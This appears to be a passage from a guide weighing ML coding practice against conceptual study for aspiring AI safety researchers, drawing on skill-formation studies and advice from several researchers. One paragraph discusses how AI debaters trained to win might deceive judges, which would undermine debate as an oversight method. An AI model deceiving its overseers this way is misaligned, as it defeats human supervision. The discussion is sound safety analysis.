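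*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study, found a similar weakness using a different measure. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same topics as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts rated AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and the AI proposals trailed most on their chance of success.

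### Learning to program with AI help

The best direct evidence against students letting AI agents do their exercises is a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

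The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes dealing with the assistant.

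How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
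| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Only the comparison between the two main groups is randomised. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener or better programmers, and the 86% comes from two people. The experiment also differs from a course. Participants had programmed for at least a year, used a GPT-4o chatbot rather than a modern agent, and had been told to finish as fast as possible. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

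Other research supports this less directly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better with AI help, but their ability without it stays flat or falls, though much depends on how the help works. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those linked to teams at two elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to practise more while others use it to avoid practising, but an observational study cannot establish that.

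### Which coding skills to practise

Typing code from memory is losing value, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents wrote all the code for two research projects. Nanda thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of coding, and he partly credits better models for a striking improvement in the people he supervised over six months. Students therefore have little reason to memorise PyTorch's functions, or to write plotting scripts by hand once they understand them, unless they are preparing for a coding test that forbids AI, which some fellowships still set.

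The experiment with Trio shows that people learn less about a new tool when an assistant is there to do the work, and that debugging suffers most. It does not show that they will still need to debug in five years. The case for learning to read and debug code therefore assumes that someone will still have to notice when an agent's code is wrong. Agents already find and fix many of their own errors, so the errors left for people will tend to be those that cause no crash or warning.

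More studies support learning to judge experiments, though each has clear limits. The agents' papers failed because of poor choices of data and conclusions that did not follow, and models still trail researchers at picking good proposals. This is also one argument for reading theory early. But Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and nobody knows how soon. None of these studies shows that writing a transformer by hand makes someone a better judge of experiments. Nanda and most course organisers believe that hands-on work helps, but the past participant quoted above found that solving ARENA's exercises had done little for their research.

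For now, a sensible compromise is for students to write the core exercises, such as backpropagation and GPT-2, by hand once, and to ask an AI assistant for explanations rather than solutions. They should try to find the cause of an error before asking the assistant about it. Once they have done the exercises, they can give routine code to an agent and spend the time they save checking its work.

The digit classifier is good for practice. A student can ask an agent for several versions of the program, including one that converts the scores into probabilities twice, and then try to identify the faulty one from the training results alone.

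## The case for learning the concepts first

A student can learn to find the faults in an experiment without learning to judge whether it was worth running. People who want concepts to come first usually start from this gap but draw different conclusions. Some think early ML training leads people to work on the wrong problems. Others only want students to read enough to choose a problem before they train to work on it. Another argument is that people with ML skills and little grounding in safety may end up making AI more capable rather than safer.

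### Choosing the right problem

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), the independent researcher John Wentworth wrote that probably the most common mistake newcomers make is to have no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are, or how their work would remove them. He recommended starting by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how you are going to solve them. These questions come from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked the chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and later why they were not working on them.

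Wentworth also told newcomers to read a lot early on, mainly to learn which strategies had already failed. But he was writing for people who already had the technical skills, which he put at roughly graduate level. For everyone else, his *Study Guide* (2021) recommends a broad technical education rather than a reading list about AI risk. It covers programming in at least three languages, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, optimisation, probability, algorithms, economics and biology. He wanted students to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them.

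The guide also recommends hands-on ML, even for theorists. Wentworth criticized introductory courses that only show students which functions to call, because he considered them basically useless for theoretical work. He wanted students to build as much as possible from scratch, as they do when Mukobi has them write backpropagation themselves. Wentworth therefore agrees with the career guides that researchers should learn to code, but disagrees about how much else they need to know.

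His criticism of the field became much harsher later. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) he compared most safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is, although he lost them in the park. He explained how this could happen with two imaginary graduates:

- Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance.
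- Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Over time this leaves a field full of Bobs, whether or not their problems matter.

Wentworth assumes that most researchers work this way, so his story explains a pattern without proving that it exists. The story is also a poor argument for beginners to read first, because Alice picked the harder problem, understood it well, and still made no progress. Wentworth thinks people like her lack technical ability. He puts the level needed at about that of a physics postdoc and, having tried to train people, doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. A student who finds him convincing should take more maths and physics, which is different from reading alignment posts instead of learning PyTorch.

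A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought much of what Wentworth described was sensible, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people at MATS.

TsviBT (2025) takes a stronger position in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. TsviBT, who writes under a pen name and spent about a decade on these problems, thinks that people who deal only with "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will stick to problems that are easy to study instead of the core ones. The guide's main exercise is to invent a complete plan for a safe and useful AGI, then find the fundamental reason it cannot work. TsviBT advises beginners to do this with about five plans before working on components, because someone who studies only one component may not notice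 that the hard part has moved to another.

But TsviBT recommends little reading beyond some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, because nobody has managed to write down the right list of problems. TsviBT acknowledges giving no evidence for any of this.

The comments under *AGI safety career advice* include a good example of this kind of analysis. Ngo had recommended research on debate. One reader objected that debaters trained to win will say whatever wins. The reader argued that giving them tools to expose each other's deception does not help unless something also makes them use the tools honestly, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve. A defender replied that debate only has to work until it has aligned an AI that can solve alignment for its successor. The reader answered that nobody knows when debate will stop working. A student can follow this exchange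 with very little coding, and might then decide to look for the point where debate fails instead of trying to improve it.

### Theory without ML engineering

Roman Leventov made a narrower complaint in a 2023 open letter to the organisers of MATS. He had worked as an engineer for ten years and had built databases and distributed systems. He thought courses where people build basic neural networks were an inefficient use of time for researchers interested in theory.

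He wanted these researchers to study general scientific theories of how deep networks work, and to choose interpretability experiments that test those theories' predictions. He also asked for more seminars on the philosophy and methods of science. He thought researchers would learn far more by studying other people's mistakes than by spending years on engineering and making their own.

One critic replied that engineering forces people to think concretely, and that quick experiments make it harder to stay wrong. Another pointed out that students in older sciences learn by spending years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. Leventov's main evidence was his own career, but he had already done those ten years of practice when he judged that other people could skip them. He also limited the claim to theoretical research and conceded that someone joining a team with a clear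 agenda needs much less philosophy of science, so his argument doesn't cover most research engineers.

Ngo's rule is that junior researchers' conceptual work is useless until it becomes code or a theorem, and this applies to both TsviBT and Leventov. Ngo also listed Wentworth's research on whether different minds tend to form the same abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrate.

Ngo's rule protects beginners from spending a year on an idea that nobody can check. Its drawback, as Wentworth's story shows, is that anyone who has to produce something tangible will tend to choose a problem that yields tangible results. The rule would have led Alice to drop her problem even sooner. A student who writes well but codes badly could reasonably try threat modelling, the main exception Ngo allowed. They could start with the reading he recommends: his own 2022 paper and reports by Joe Carlsmith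 and Ajeya Cotra.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, recommended learning both the concepts and ML. He told newcomers to think hard about alignment and form their own views on the core questions. He said so little was publicly available that they might as well read nearly all of it. He also wanted them to understand ML fairly deeply and be able to implement algorithms and run experiments. He had spent three to six months learning ML on his own and found it useful for getting started, though a bit of a digression. He would probably recommend the same to others, but not studying anything further afield.

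Three to six months of full-time study is about 500 to 1,000 hours, well above the 300-hour budget. Reading nearly everything is no longer realistic now that thousands of people pass through research fellowships each year. But his suggestion to make one small piece of progress alone as a way to get a mentor is still useful. That progress can be a replication with a minor addition or a new idea about a core problem, so the suggestion suits both kinds of student.

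### Different jobs and different forecasts

Much of this disagreement arises because the writers were advising different people. Wentworth wrote for people who would set their own agenda and live on grants, and said that joining an organisation was not his main topic. TsviBT tells anyone who is mainly looking for a job to find another guide. Ngo wrote for junior researchers who need a mentor and will probably work with neural networks.

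Employers that do theoretical research select for different things. According to 80,000 Hours, the Alignment Research Center was open to hiring people with no research background. The qualities it looked for were creativity, experience designing algorithms or proving theorems, broad knowledge of maths and computer science, and a lot of prior thought about alignment, with no mention of ML engineering.

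80,000 Hours also suggests a fairly quick way to find out whether theory suits you. You spend 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic, then another 10 to 100 hours trying to think of new ideas about it. One of its suggested topics is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice got stuck on. Getting stuck on it too would be disappointing but not surprising, and you would have spent at most 200 hours.

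Knowing the job does not settle everything, because the two sides also disagree about whether safety methods developed on today's models will keep working on much more capable ones. If they will, Bob's experiments are useful and a student should learn to run them. Otherwise, the field needs ideas that researchers may never get from experiments on current models.

Researchers are sharply divided on whether current alignment strategies will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he thought they would be and saw "no point" in more speculative work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress in alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Five months later, researchers from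 the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, founded a nonprofit called Sequent because they believe "alignment is not on track" (Clark, *Import AI 461*, 2026).

But the pessimists at Sequent have not given up on ML. One of Sequent's leaders, Geoffrey Irving, helped develop the main method now used to align language models and also did theoretical work on debate. Another, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which applies its theory to models with billions of parameters.

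Ngo has moved towards theory himself. In 2023 he was not optimistic that any of the theoretical directions he listed would succeed, but in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) he is excited about using agent foundations to align AI built from neural networks. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals. An early contributor to the field replied that it had little connection to the AI companies are building now. Ngo's change of mind is a good reason for a strong mathematician to look at theory again, but it does not show that a beginner can do useful theory without first learning how networks behave. Ngo himself listed understanding ML theory as a requirement for the work.

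### Reading enough to choose a target

The milder case for learning concepts first is easier to accept. The practitioner's guide that puts the choice of problem first argues that if applicants do not care about any problem in AI safety, hiring managers will not care how well they code. It also warns readers not to agree with every concern in the field, since predictions about AI are hard and many will turn out to be wrong.

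A careers adviser who has spoken to hundreds of people trying to enter AI safety recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading in total, at about 30 minutes a day, perhaps over coffee or as podcasts on the way to work. At that rate the reading takes about seven weeks and leaves the longer sessions free for coding. The total is close to the 30 hours in the budget above, and Mukobi's plan begins with a similar step.

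The adviser sets a clear stopping point, which is being able to talk for half an hour with someone at a safety conference and leave them thinking that you understand the core problems and a few possible solutions. By then you should have tentative answers to these questions:

- How fast might AI progress over the next few years?
- Which problems seem most pressing as a result?
- Which organisations have a believable account of how their work will help?

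The adviser adds that most jobs do not require implementing a transformer, and that it is often enough to know what one is and why it matters. This claim is about all jobs in the field, including policy and operations, so it is not a reason for a future research engineer to skip implementing one.

The skills a student should practise depend on the kind of research they want to do. The practitioner's guide recommends Inspect, a software library for testing models, to people who want to work on evaluations. People who choose interpretability need a thorough understanding of transformers and TransformerLens, a library for examining the internals of language models. Someone aiming to work on theory may need a course on proofs more than either library.

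This plan's weakness is that beginners will often choose badly. Even experienced researchers frequently disagree about which safety proposals are better, and 25 hours of reading will not give a beginner better judgement than theirs. The practitioner accepts this and advises newcomers to borrow research ideas from senior people.

In empirical work, a student who changes direction after three months loses only the specialised part of what they learned, because Python, PyTorch and transformers are useful for both evaluations and interpretability. The initial choice matters more for a student who might become a theorist, since they might spend those months on quite different courses. Early reading is therefore most valuable to students with strong maths who do not yet know which kind of research they want to do.

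### The risk of advancing AI capabilities

80,000 Hours lists "some risk of doing harm" as the most important downside of a career in technical safety. The risk comes partly from the research itself, since some people in the field believe that others' safety strategies actively increase the danger. It also comes from jobs people take to gain experience, which may involve making AI more capable. 80,000 Hours reports that views differ on whether such work is harmful, and thinks that knowing the basics of safety can help people make these decisions.

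The same career review recommends learning ML engineering on the job and says the best places to do that are probably the leading AI companies. A student who follows this advice may face the hardest ethical decision of their career at its start, when they know least about safety.

Ngo's history of the field, *What just happened?*, is a reason to doubt that more reading would solve the problem. It argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to speed up its development. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Christiano, Irving and other safety researchers developed RLHF at OpenAI, partly as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. RLHF also made language models much more useful as products.

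He gives other cases. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, attracted safety researchers because a model that can look things up might be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. At DeepMind, Irving helped start work on its first large language model, and Ngo recalls people there arguing that safety research needed larger models.

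These researchers had already studied the concepts. Christiano had been writing about alignment for years and had advised others to think hard about it. Ngo blames motivated reasoning more than ignorance. He says people found safety arguments for work that also brought money, prestige and influence, and their colleagues were reluctant to challenge them. He includes himself in this criticism, having worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

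Christiano disputes part of this history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo responds by citing an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. That is good evidence that RLHF made models more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how long companies would have taken to find another way. Ngo himself is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. One reader's simpler explanation is that capabilities were much easier to improve than alignment.

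So there is little historical evidence that conceptual grounding keeps people from advancing capabilities. It might still help someone who has never heard the arguments and would otherwise take the first ML job on offer. Courses can also select for motivation, as ARENA does. To find out whether the order of study affects this, someone would have to follow students for several years and compare where those who read first and those who coded first end up working.

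A student can safely learn to train a digit classifier and rebuild GPT-2 before reading much about safety, because neither exercise speeds up AI. The reading becomes important before they accept a job or choose a research project. Ngo's criticism of the early RLHF papers suggests asking at that point whether someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done the same work. If so, the student should be able to explain what makes it safety research, and should discuss that explanation with someone who has no stake in the project.
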